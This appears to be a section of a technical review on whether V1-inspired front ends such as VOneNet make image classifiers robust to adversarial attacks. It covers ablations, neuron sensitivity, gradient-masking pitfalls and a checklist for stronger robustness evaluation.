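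The attacks were PGD, with two budgets for each norm: 1/1020 and 1/255 in L-infinity, 0.15 and 0.6 in L2, and 40 and 160 in L1. Because the noise makes the gradients noisy, each attack step followed the average of ten gradients. The attacks got stronger with more steps, and a large enough budget reduced accuracy to zero, as it should.

These budgets are very small. An ordinary image file stores colour values in steps of 1/255, so saving the image would erase a change of 1/1020 through rounding. The larger L-infinity budget is a single step. Dapello and colleagues chose the smaller budgets to spread out the scores of networks without adversarial training. This is reasonable for comparing those networks, but the scores are weak evidence of how well they would resist a determined attacker. When Su and Kempe re-tested the front end on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, most of its advantage was gone.

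The small budgets also make adversarial training look worse than it should. Training the ResNet50 against an L-infinity budget of 4/255, four times the largest in the test, lowered its clean accuracy by 13 points. A network trained against 1/255 would have been a fairer comparison and would probably have lost less clean accuracy.

Adversarial training has also improved since 2020. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists the accuracy of four adversarially trained networks at 4/255 under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. A ResNet-101 scored 42.2% under attack, and its clean accuracy of 71.0% was about the same as VOneResNet50's. Swin-L, a much larger transformer, scored 62.3% under attack and 79.7% on clean images. The lower clean accuracy of adversarially trained networks is therefore a weaker argument for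 a V1-like front end than it was in 2020.

### Removing one part at a time

To find out which parts mattered, Dapello and colleagues changed or removed one part at a time and retrained the network each time. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the complete VOneResNet50.

| Change to the front end | White-box | Corruption | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter settings drawn uniformly, not from primate data | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
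| No high-frequency filters | −3.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
| No low-frequency filters | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| No complex cells | −4.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| No simple cells | −2.0 | −4.8 | −2.1 |
| No noise | −30.6 | +1.5 | +2.6 |

Removing the noise reduced accuracy under attack far more than any other change. Without it, white-box accuracy was 20.5%, only about 4 points above the ordinary ResNet50, but accuracy on corrupted and clean images went up.

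The small contribution of the filters fits earlier work. *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019) reports that Gabor layers raised a small network's accuracy under attack on handwritten digits from 4.39% to 7.94%, a relative gain of 80% but an absolute gain of less than 4 percentage points.

Removing the high-frequency filters lowered accuracy under white-box attack by 3.8 points, even though attacks on ordinary networks work mostly through fine detail. Clean accuracy fell by even more, so the network may simply have become worse at recognising objects. The same change improved accuracy on corrupted images, mainly those with noise or blur.

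Drawing the filter settings from primate data made no clear difference under attack and a difference of about 1 point on corruptions. Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, found a larger effect on Tiny ImageNet with a noise-free front end. Uniform settings lowered corruption accuracy by 8.72% in relative terms, with a drop on all 15 corruptions, which cancelled the front end's advantage over an ordinary ResNet18. Copying the primate distributions therefore seems worthwhile for corruptions, although the size of the benefit depends on the experimental setup.

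Noise helps more with the V1 filters than without them, so the table doesn't show that noise alone adds 30 points. Dapello and colleagues also added the same noise to the first block of an ordinary ResNet50 and measured its effect on the mean of white-box and corruption accuracy. The noise adds about 14.6 points to this mean when the V1 filters are present and less than half as much when they aren't. The filters without noise add about 3.5. The separate gains therefore total less than 11 points, while the complete front end gains 18, so at least 7 points come from combining the two.

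It is unclear why the fixed filters and the noise work better together. One speculative explanation is that a trainable first layer may learn to produce larger responses, which would make the noise relatively smaller because it grows only with the square root of the response. Fixed filters can't do this. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (Dapello, Feather and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up on how the noise works, left the exact role of the filters to future work.

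### What the noise does

The noise could hide an adversarial change when the network is in use, or it could force the later layers to learn features that tolerate small changes. To separate these effects, Dapello and colleagues trained VOneResNet50 with noise and then switched it off during both the attack and the test. The network kept over half of its gain in white-box accuracy, so it scored above about 34%, compared with 16.4% for the ordinary ResNet50. Most of the benefit therefore came from training with noise. Because the noise was off during the attack, randomness can't have stopped the attacker, although this doesn't rule out every form of gradient masking.

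Where the noise enters probably matters too. One network in the first table was trained with noise added to the image pixels instead of the V1 responses, and it was hardly better than the ordinary ResNet50 under attack. The two methods differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

The rest of the benefit comes from noise during use, and Dapello, Feather and colleagues studied how it arises. The noise makes the network respond slightly differently each time it is shown the same image, so many presentations produce a cloud of responses. An adversarial change to the image moves the cloud. If the move is small compared with the cloud's width, the old and new clouds overlap, and the later layers often can't distinguish between responses from the two. To measure the overlap, the researchers trained a linear classifier to separate responses to clean and attacked versions of the same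 image. It did badly when the attack was allowed only a small change to the image, and better as the allowed change grew.

A rough calculation suggests why the protection runs out. Suppose an attack raises the response of a unit at 0.324 spikes by 0.05. That is less than a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, too small to detect in one unit. But if the attack raises 1,000 such units by the same amount, their sum rises by 50, while the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only 18. The later layers take such weighted sums, so a white-box attacker has the same advantage over random noise here as with a weighted sum of pixels.

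More noise would hide larger adversarial changes, but it also makes the network's responses to different categories overlap. When Dapello, Feather and colleagues added noise to a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell steadily, while accuracy under attack was best at an intermediate noise level. A designer has to find the best level by experiment, and it depends on how large a change the attacker can make.

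The noise doesn't need to be especially biological. A version of VOneResNet50 with plain Gaussian noise of the same size for every unit performed about as well as the original on both clean and attacked images. Adding noise to a model of the inner ear also helped a speech recognition network. As in VOneResNet50, noise during training alone made the network more robust, and leaving it on during the attack helped further. With noise in both phases, the network was only slightly less accurate under attack than an adversarially trained one. These results suggest the noise is more a general training method than something special to V1.

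### Does a better match to V1 mean more robustness?

Dapello and colleagues had built VOneNet because networks that better predicted the responses of V1 neurons also tended to be more accurate under the weaker attacks. Across 30 networks, tested on the responses of 102 macaque V1 neurons to 450 images of textures and noise, the correlation was 0.85, or 0.73 without the three adversarially trained networks. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (Kong, Margalit and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar correlation of 0.77, with 40 networks and recordings from different macaque neurons.

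The correlation may not mean that matching V1 makes a network robust. Kong and colleagues also found that adversarially trained ResNets predicted V1 better than ordinary versions of the same networks. So making a network robust can improve its match to V1, whereas a designer needs a better match to make the network robust. VOneNet is also evidence that a good match isn't enough. It predicts V1 responses about equally well with and without noise, but the two versions differ by 30.6 points under attack.

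Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tested the broader idea that more brain-like networks are more robust. They ran AutoAttack on 118 networks, with L-infinity budgets up to 1/255, and compared robust accuracy with scores on 106 benchmarks of brain-like responses, human-like behaviour and performance on vision tasks. The average score on the neural benchmarks explained at most 13% of the variance in robust accuracy, whereas a correlation of 0.85 would explain 72%. Some individual benchmarks explained much more, including one that uses V1 responses to textures. Many of the behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robustness at the two larger budgets. This larger test seems to support the link between V1 and robustness, but not the general claim. The sample contained no VOneNets, because AutoAttack would not run on the seven that were available.

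A better test is to make a network more brain-like and see whether its robustness improves. Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, trained networks both to classify ImageNet images and to match the responses of one area of the human visual system. They predicted those responses from brain scans of people looking at photographs. Matching any of the seven areas made the network more robust than the controls, some of which were trained to match brain responses to the wrong images. This supports the idea that making a network more brain-like can make it more robust. However, V1 and the next area, V2, helped least, and the most advanced area helped most, so V1 may be the least useful part of the visual system to copy.

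A follow-up paper, *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026), found that the more robust of these networks relied more on a band of middle spatial frequencies that is important for human object recognition, with a rank correlation of 0.98. But training networks to rely on that band directly did not improve robustness and sometimes reduced it, so the correlation was not good evidence that relying on the band makes networks robust. Training networks to rely on low frequencies helped a little.

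Robustness also doesn't make a network brain-like in general. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) reports that nine adversarially trained networks were a poor match for macaque V4 and inferior temporal cortex (IT), two later visual areas. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which two robust networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each of the four networks used to make the images agreed with people about half the time. Their average had to be 50%, because whenever a person agreed with one network of a pair, they disagreed with the other. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that weren't used to make the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

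### How robust are real neurons?

Copying neurons to gain robustness makes most sense if the neurons are robust themselves. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, tested this by attacking 21 recording sites in a monkey's IT, the last stage of the visual pathway for recognising objects. They defined the sensitivity of site $i$ as

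$$\tilde s_i(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{\sigma_i}\;\mathbb E_x\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon}\big|r_i(x)-r_i(x+\delta)\big|\right]$$

where $r_i$ is the site's response and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of its responses to many clean images. Dividing by $\sigma_i$ allows a comparison with units in a network, for which the same formula applies.

An attacker can't compute a brain's gradients, so Guo and colleagues fitted an adversarially trained network to the recordings, attacked that network with PGD and showed the resulting images to the monkey. They then used the new responses to improve the fit and repeated the process over six days. Between the second day and the sixth, the effect of the smallest changes to the images grew 2.7-fold.

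The monkey IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than units near the output of an ordinary ResNet50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. The attacks on the networks used their actual gradients, while the attack on the monkey relied on an imperfect model of its brain, so a better attack could only show the neurons to be more sensitive.

An attack with an average L2 budget of about 4 could make a site respond as strongly to an image from its least preferred category as it normally did to images from its most preferred category. At a budget of 1, the attack still changed the neurons' responses, although people who saw the clean and altered images one after the other were barely better than chance at telling them apart.

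This experiment doesn't establish how robust V1 is, because IT comes several stages later. Its smallest L2 budget was also larger than 0.6, the largest that Dapello and colleagues used on VOneNet. Still, the result weakens the assumption that biological neurons are more robust than artificial networks.

It is also puzzling, because monkeys and people seem to recognise objects reliably despite having such sensitive neurons. Guo and colleagues suggest that primate vision may be less robust than we think, or that the brain corrects the errors when it combines the responses of many neurons. If the brain does correct them, a front end that copies V1 neurons and passes their responses to an ordinary network leaves out the step that makes vision reliable.

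## Check whether an adversarial gain is gradient masking

An attack searches for an adversarial example within the perturbation budget. If the search fails, either no adversarial example exists or the attack missed one, and the measured robust accuracy is the same in both cases. Before crediting a V1-like front end with an adversarial gain, a tester has to rule out that the attack missed adversarial examples that exist.

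Attacks can fail for trivial reasons. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an undefended network whose final scores are rounded very finely. The rounding barely changes the network's answers, so nearly all of its adversarial examples still fool it. But the rounded scores change in steps as the image changes, so their gradient is zero or undefined everywhere, and PGD has no direction to follow. An attacker could still break the network by making slightly larger changes to the image and measuring how the scores respond.

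### Shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied nine defences that claimed white-box robustness without proof, all from one year of a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the paper's attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. The paper describes three ways a defence's design can mask the gradient, and each has a counterpart among brain-like mechanisms.

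A gradient is shattered when it doesn't exist or is wrong because of a sudden step in the network or numerical error. Hard firing thresholds can cause this, and so can winner-take-all competition, in which the strongest units silence the rest.

The risk with neuronal noise is a stochastic gradient, which changes from one run to the next because the network is random. Each run uses a new draw of the noise, so its gradient describes the network with that draw only.

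Gradients can vanish or explode in a long chain of computation because the gradient is a product of many derivatives, which can shrink to almost nothing or grow without limit. Athalye and colleagues found this problem in defences that run a network repeatedly on its own output. A normalization circuit that takes many steps to settle, like the one Rawat and colleagues studied, could have it too. Saturation also makes gradients vanish, because a saturated unit multiplies the gradient by a number close to zero. If the product becomes too small for the computer to represent, it is rounded to exactly zero, which is a shattered gradient.

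Divisive normalization saturates more gently than the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any input to a value between 0 and 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoid of 18 rounds to exactly 1, so its derivative, usually computed as the output times one minus the output, becomes exactly 0. For a unit alone in its pool, with $n=2$ and $\sigma=\gamma=1$, the cortical formula still has a derivative of 0.00034 at a drive of 18. Divisive normalization by itself is therefore less likely to produce gradients of exactly 0, although several saturated layers in a row can still make the gradient very small.

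### Saturated networks inspired by dendrites

The clearest case of saturation fooling an attack comes from Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*. They started from the idea that adversarial attacks exploit weighted sums over many inputs, which real neurons may avoid. A neuron receives its inputs on branches called dendrites, where active electrical processes let only about ten to a hundred inputs add up linearly and make parts of the dendrite behave like switches. A small change to the input rarely flips a switch that is far from its threshold.

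Nayebi and Ganguli didn't model dendrites. They added a penalty to the training loss that pushes every unit towards a flat part of its response curve:

$$\lambda\sum_{l}\sum_{i}\phi_c(h_i^l)$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the input to unit $i$ in layer $l$, $\phi_c$ measures how far that unit is from saturation, and $\lambda$, which increased gradually during training, sets the strength of the penalty. For sigmoid units, $\phi_c$ is the derivative of the sigmoid, so training reduced the derivative that gradient attacks rely on.

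They tested the networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using FGSM with an L-infinity budget of 0.25. The table gives accuracy under attack.

| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training with FGSM | Saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0% | 81.71% | 94.43% |
| ReLU (rectifier) | 0.41% | 91.04% | 94.59% |
| Convolutional | 5.62% | 83.83% | 98.45% |

The saturated networks were trained without adversarial examples and had a clean accuracy of 95% to 99%. They also resisted much longer attacks. In some cases, such as trying to make a network classify a 3 as a 7, gradient descent failed even after 30 million steps. A method that also estimates the curvature of the loss still failed in most cases after 1,000 steps, while one or two steps were usually enough to fool ordinary networks.

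Nayebi and Ganguli explained this by the shape of the function the network had learned. The output stayed almost constant for a long distance along the path from an image of one digit to an image of another, then switched abruptly. Such a network is robust if the switch is far from every image. But a gradient attack fails where the output is almost constant, even if the switch is nearby, so the failed attacks couldn't show how far away it was.

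Within weeks, Brendel and Bethge (2017) replied in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*. They trained their own three-layer networks with the same penalty and reproduced the effect. The saturated sigmoid network scored 97.2% on clean images and 96.6% under FGSM. More than 98% of the elements in its gradients were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, every element was zero. FGSM changes each pixel according to the sign of its gradient, and the sign of zero is zero, so the attack left these images unchanged. It succeeded on 62% of the remaining images.

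Brendel and Bethge calculated the FGSM step on a copy of the network with less steep sigmoids. This change hardly affects a saturated network's output, since its units stay close to 0 or 1, but it makes the gradients large enough to compute. When they tested the original network on the resulting images, accuracy fell from 96.6% to 1.7%. In the ReLU network, the saturation was in the final softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. Scaling down the last layer's activations while calculating the gradient cut accuracy from 98.0% to 8.4%.

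Brendel and Bethge didn't have the original code, so they couldn't be certain that the same attack would break the original networks. They also didn't test a convolutional network, the type with the highest score. They concluded only that nobody had yet shown the robustness to be more than a numerical artefact. That is still a serious objection, because the networks they trained with the same method only seemed robust.

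### Winner-take-all

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng deliberately hid gradients in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2019), which Nayebi and Ganguli did not set out to do. Their activation function keeps the $k$ largest values in a layer and sets the others to zero. It is based on models of competition between neurons and resembles divisive normalization with a very large exponent.

Suppose a layer has activations (3.00, 2.99, 1.00) and $k=1$. The output is (3.00, 0, 0). Raising the second activation by 0.02 changes the output to (0, 3.01, 0), so the next layer receives a completely different signal. The gradient at the original point doesn't reflect this jump, because the second unit's output there is zero. Xiao and colleagues proved that in a wide enough layer such jumps are so dense that even a small change to the input is likely to cross one. Attackers often get around a jump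 by substituting a smooth approximation, but Xiao and colleagues knew of none for this function. They argued that the errors of any approximation would build up from layer to layer and defeat the attack.

Tramèr and colleagues attacked the released networks on CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The claimed accuracy was 13.1% with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training. They first ran PGD for 400 steps, compared with 20 to 40 in the original tests. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. This happened because the loss, when plotted near an image, was flat, then jumped to a new level, then was flat again, all within a change of 0.1% to the input.

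The slope at a single point was useless, so they estimated the average slope over a wider neighbourhood, using 20,000 random perturbations about as large as the budget. After 100 steps of this attack, which needed no smooth approximation, accuracy was 0% with ordinary training and 0.16% with adversarial training.

The second figure is more damaging because a CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained without this defence classifies close to half its images correctly at the same perturbation budget. Adding winner-take-all therefore destroyed the protection that adversarial training provides. If masked gradients weaken the attack used in adversarial training, the network trains on examples that are too easy.

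### When AutoAttack gives the wrong answer

Tuning an attack for each defence takes time and skill, so many researchers use AutoAttack. It runs three gradient attacks without manual tuning, then Square, which needs no gradients and tries random changes to square patches of the image. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as a standard for measuring robustness. It is a good minimum test, but it can greatly overestimate a model's robustness.

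Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, placed a small denoising network with a skip connection in front of an ordinary classifier. The denoiser was fully differentiable and had no randomness. They froze the classifier and adversarially trained only the denoiser, for at most one pass through the data and at a tiny learning rate, so it passed images on almost unchanged. The attack budget for the results below was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

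| Network with front end | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | Square | Attack that bypasses the front end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 91% | 88% | 75% | 1% | 0% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 82% | 79% | 48% | 21% | 0% |

The last attack computes the gradient as if the front end weren't there, then tests the resulting image on the complete network. Since the front end barely alters the image, this gradient is accurate enough.

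Square exposed the problem in single networks, so the full AutoAttack would have caught it there. But AutoAttack missed it when Boytsov and colleagues chose at random among three such networks each time they processed an image. When the classifiers had some adversarial training of their own, the ensemble's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.8% under AutoAttack, but only 18.2% on adversarial examples made using the classifiers without their front ends.

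A V1-like front end with neuronal noise similarly puts a processing stage before an ordinary classifier and adds randomness to every run. These results mean that a high AutoAttack score can't establish whether such a front end masks gradients, though they don't show that it does. AutoAttack has a separate version for random networks, which leaves out Square, and the standard version prints only an easily missed warning when it detects randomness. A tester can accidentally make a network random by leaving it in training mode with dropout (the random silencing of units) switched on.

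### The checks, in order

Most of the checks below come from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) and from Athalye and colleagues. Repairs to the gradient come first because the later comparisons mean little if the gradient is broken.

| Check | Sign of masking or a weak attack |
|---|---|
| Differentiate through every stage | Gradients are missing or mostly exact zeros |
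| Average gradients over the noise | Accuracy keeps falling as the average includes more runs |
| Raise the budget | Accuracy levels off above zero |
| Compare one step with many | FGSM beats PGD, or extra steps keep lowering accuracy |
| Try gradient-free and transfer attacks | Either one beats PGD |
| Write an adaptive attack | Accuracy falls far below the result of standard attacks |
| Report the lowest accuracy found | The combined figure is far below that of any single attack |

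An attack has to include every stage of the defence, and some stages have no useful derivative. The standard remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real network forwards, but calculates the gradient as if a smooth function had replaced the difficult stage, such as a steep sigmoid in place of a hard threshold. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA on thermometer encoding, a defence that turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its claimed accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50% without adversarial training and 80% with it. BPDA reduced these to 0% and 30%. Using the smooth function in both directions worked much less well, because the attack was then computed on a slightly different network.

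For a network with noise, the attacker needs the gradient of the average loss, which is the average of the gradients over many draws $r_i$ of the noise:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb E_r\big[L(f_r(x),y)\big]\approx\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x L\big(f_{r_i}(x),y\big)$$

Averaging the gradient over several runs is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Suppose one element of the gradient has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation ten times the element's true value. A single run then gives the right sign only 54% of the time. Averaging 10 runs raises this to 62%, and averaging 100 raises it to 84%. The number needed varies between defences. Ten runs were enough against a defence that randomly silences units, while Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) needed about 100 in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. It helps to fix the noise to one draw first.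 If the attack still fails, something other than the noise is the problem.

Noise also makes attacks harder to score. Tramèr and colleagues found one random defence that misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could succeed by submitting the same image repeatedly. In some tests, Athalye and colleagues guarded against such chance errors by counting an attack as successful only if the network was wrong in all ten runs. A report should state which rule it uses for counting successes.

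Raising the attack's budget can reveal gradient masking. An attacker with no limit can replace the image with one from another category, so accuracy must reach zero. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), one iterative attack left a network with 16% accuracy at a budget of 255/255, which allows any image, because the usual loss function was masking the gradient. Boytsov and colleagues saw the same sign of masking in their networks. However, the check catches only severe masking, because an attack that works with a huge budget may still fail with a small one.

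PGD takes many steps and should do at least as well as FGSM, which takes one, so a stronger result from FGSM suggests that PGD is getting stuck. The tester should also double the number of PGD steps until accuracy stops falling. According to Carlini and colleagues, white-box attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps. Comparing step counts would not have exposed the saturated networks, where one step and 30 million steps both failed for lack of a gradient.

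Gradient-free attacks have less information than white-box attacks, so they should do worse. The simplest samples 100,000 or more random points within the budget. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes adversarial examples on a similar network, ideally the same one without its defence, and tries them on the defended network. Thermometer encoding failed this check in its own paper, because transferred examples cut accuracy to 67% while the white-box attack left it at 80%.

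*Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One resisted attacks that used its own gradients but not black-box attacks. Another had a better result, with attacks that used its true gradients being the strongest or a close second, although there were signs of masking at 16/255.

A failed gradient-free or transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time. Gradient-free attacks work poorly against randomized models. When Boytsov and colleagues chose at random among three undefended CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy was 76% under the gradient-free Square attack and 2% under plain PGD. Square's failure against a front end with neuronal noise would therefore be very weak evidence that the front end is robust.

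### Write an attack for this defence

An adaptive attack starts from the question of which part of the defence is stopping the standard attacks. Zhang and colleagues did this for *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024), a defence partly inspired by the small involuntary movements of the human eye. It gives the network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, then combines predictions from several layers with an operation called CrossMax, which limits the influence of any one layer. The attack grew in stages, each tested on 100 images at 8/255:

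| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Made on a copy that takes a plain average instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With gradients averaged over the noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With a different loss, more steps and more averaging | 11.3% | 13.8% |

None of these techniques was new. The largest drop on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax, which was masking the gradient. The defence had also seemed trustworthy because unlimited attacks on it produced recognisable pictures, such as cat-like features when the target was "cat". Robust networks often have this property, but here a network with little robustness had it too.

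The equivalent for a brain-like front end is to make adversarial examples on a version of the same network that is easier to attack, then test them on the original. That version might have less noise, a lower exponent or a larger constant in the divisor. If its outputs are nearly the same as the original's, its adversarial examples are likely to transfer.

The tester can also check whether the attack itself works. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) replace only the last layer of a network. For each test image, they sample some points well inside the budget and others on its edge, then train the new layer to separate the two groups. The points on the edge are adversarial examples by construction, so a good attack should find one. They also run a random search to make sure the task isn't too easy. The original attacks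 failed this test for eleven of thirteen published defences. Other researchers had already broken nine of those, and stronger attacks broke the other two. For *Ensemble everything everywhere*, the original attack passed on only 60% of images.

The final figure should be the lowest accuracy found, taken image by image. An image counts as correct only if it survives every attack $a$ in the set $\mathcal A$:

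$$\text{robust accuracy}\le\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\;\min_{a\in\mathcal A}\;\mathbf 1\big[f(a(x))=y\big]$$

The term in brackets is 1 if the network is right and 0 if wrong. If two attacks each fool the network on 40 of 100 images, with no overlap, each attack alone leaves 60% accuracy, but the combined accuracy is 20%.

A low accuracy under attack can be wrong too. The first version of the paper by Zhang and colleagues had a bug that let perturbations grow to ten times the permitted size. One of the defence's creators found the bug, and Zhang and colleagues now save the attacked images to disk and use a separate program to check them against the original defence.

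### What a certified bound adds

A defence can pass every check and still be weak. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, nearly all of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks by their own designers. Carlini and colleagues say that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that some completely ineffective defences probably satisfy all of it. Each attack can only lower the upper bound on robust accuracy, and nobody can try every attack. Confidence in adversarial training rests partly on how well it has withstood attacks so far. Athalye and colleagues could not push an adversarially trained network's accuracy below 47% on CIFAR-10, which was consistent with the original claim.

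A certified bound is a proof that no change within the budget alters the network's answer for a particular image. The share of test images that are both classified correctly and certified is a lower bound on robust accuracy. If that share is 30% and the best attack leaves 50% of the images correct, robust accuracy is between 30% and 50%, and no future attack within the budget can bring the measured accuracy below 30%. The proof applies only to the images and the norm it covers, so it guarantees nothing about a new image. Certified bounds also tend to be low. Zimmermann and colleagues noted in 2022 that certified defences had not yet matched adversarial training.

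Randomized smoothing is the kind of certification closest to neuronal noise. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ to many copies of an image, perhaps 1,000, and takes the most common answer. If one answer has a probability $p$ above one half, no change with an L2 size below

$$R=s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the vote, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $s=0.25$ and $p=0.99$, $R$ is 0.58. That is well short of the 1.74 that an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows on a CIFAR-10 image. The guarantee is probabilistic, because the tester has to estimate $p$ from a sample.

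VOneNet's noise doesn't come with this guarantee, because the network's prediction normally comes from one run instead of a vote over many, the noise grows with the response, and it is added after the filters. To get a certificate, a designer could use noise of a fixed size, which worked about as well in the tests by Dapello and colleagues, and take a vote over many runs. If the front end never amplifies a change to the image by more than a factor $G$, the vote is then safe against any change to the image smaller than $R/G$.

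## Re-test the adversarial claims with stronger attacks

The claims in this section rest on attacks rather than certified bounds, so each is only as reliable as the attack used to test it. Most of them hold or fail depending on the perturbation budget and whether the attack's gradient passed through the brain-like part of the network.

### VOneNet's own controls

Dapello and colleagues averaged ten gradients at every PGD step and confirmed that accuracy fell to zero at a large perturbation budget. These controls are evidence against complete gradient masking, but PGD could still have missed many adversarial examples at budgets as small as 1/255.

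Noisy gradients can't explain the whole gain, because VOneResNet50 kept over half of it with the noise switched off during the attack. They could explain some of the rest if the attack's ten gradients were too few. *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2025) tested this on 500 ImageNet images at 1/255. Raising the number of gradients from 10 to 64 lowered VOneResNet50's accuracy only marginally, and taking more than about 32 PGD steps made little difference. VOneNet's robustness at this budget therefore seems real, at least against PGD.

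### The V1 front end at a standard budget

Su and Kempe tested the same front end at an L-infinity perturbation limit of 8/255, which is standard for CIFAR-10 and eight times the largest used in the original tests. They replaced the first layer of a small three-layer convolutional network with the front end and compared the result with an adversarially trained network of the same depth.

Su and Kempe also tried a front end that is not based on neural recordings, the wavelet scattering transform. Like the V1 model, it applies fixed wave-like filters at several scales and orientations. It then takes the size of each response and averages it over a small region. To recover some of the detail lost in averaging, it also passes the unaveraged sizes through the filters again. They added Gaussian noise to the output, with the same standard deviation for every unit.

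Their PGD attack took 20 steps and averaged ten gradients at each. They also ran AutoAttack in its version for random networks, and this version averages gradients too. The table shows some of their results. The numbers in brackets are the standard deviations of the plain noise, and the last column gives the lowest accuracy under any of the three attacks.

| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | Lowest |
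|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 58.1% | 33.9% | 31.5% | 26.2% | 26.2% |
| Wavelets, plain noise (0.2) | 46.1% | 26.2% | 24.8% | 39.9% | 24.8% |
| Wavelets, plain noise (0.1) | 56.3% | 24.5% | 20.7% | 39.8% | 20.7% |
| Wavelets, no noise | 76.4% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| V1, neuronal noise | 58.7% | 18.1% | 9.5% | 27.6% | 9.5% |
| V1, plain noise (0.35) | 63.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 7.2% | 0.0% |
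| V1, no noise | 64.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random filters, neuronal noise | 68.3% | 5.8% | 0.1% | 11.3% | 0.1% |

The AutoAttack column is misleading for the noisy networks. AutoAttack should be the strongest of the three attacks, and it was on all four networks without noise, including the adversarially trained one. On all 14 noisy networks that Su and Kempe tested, it was the weakest, behind even single-step FGSM. AutoAttack adjusts its step size according to whether the loss is improving, and noise in the loss may have disrupted those adjustments. The V1 network's 27.6% is weak evidence of robustness, because PGD had already found adversarial examples for most of those images. AutoAttack also greatly overestimated the robustness of the randomized ensembles that Boytsov and colleagues built.

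Judged by the lowest figures, the V1 front end kept 9.5% robust accuracy, far below the adversarially trained network's 26.2% at nearly the same clean accuracy. This was better than the undefended network's 0% but of no practical use, because CIFAR-10 has ten equally common categories and a classifier that gave every image the same answer would keep 10% under any attack. Su and Kempe's main criticism holds up: VOneNet came close to adversarial training only because the attack budgets were small.

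Their claim for wavelets holds up in part. The wavelet front end clearly beat the V1 front end under PGD. It also seems to beat adversarial training under AutoAttack, by 39.9% to 26.2%, but PGD reduced the wavelet network's accuracy to 24.8%, which erases that lead. The wavelet front end also lowers clean accuracy a lot. With the noise reduced to 0.1, the wavelet network's clean accuracy was close to the adversarially trained network's, but its lowest accuracy under attack was 5.5 points worse. Even this comparison probably overstates the wavelet network's robustness. A working AutoAttack lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy 5.3 points below its PGD score, and the noisy networks never faced an equally strong attack.

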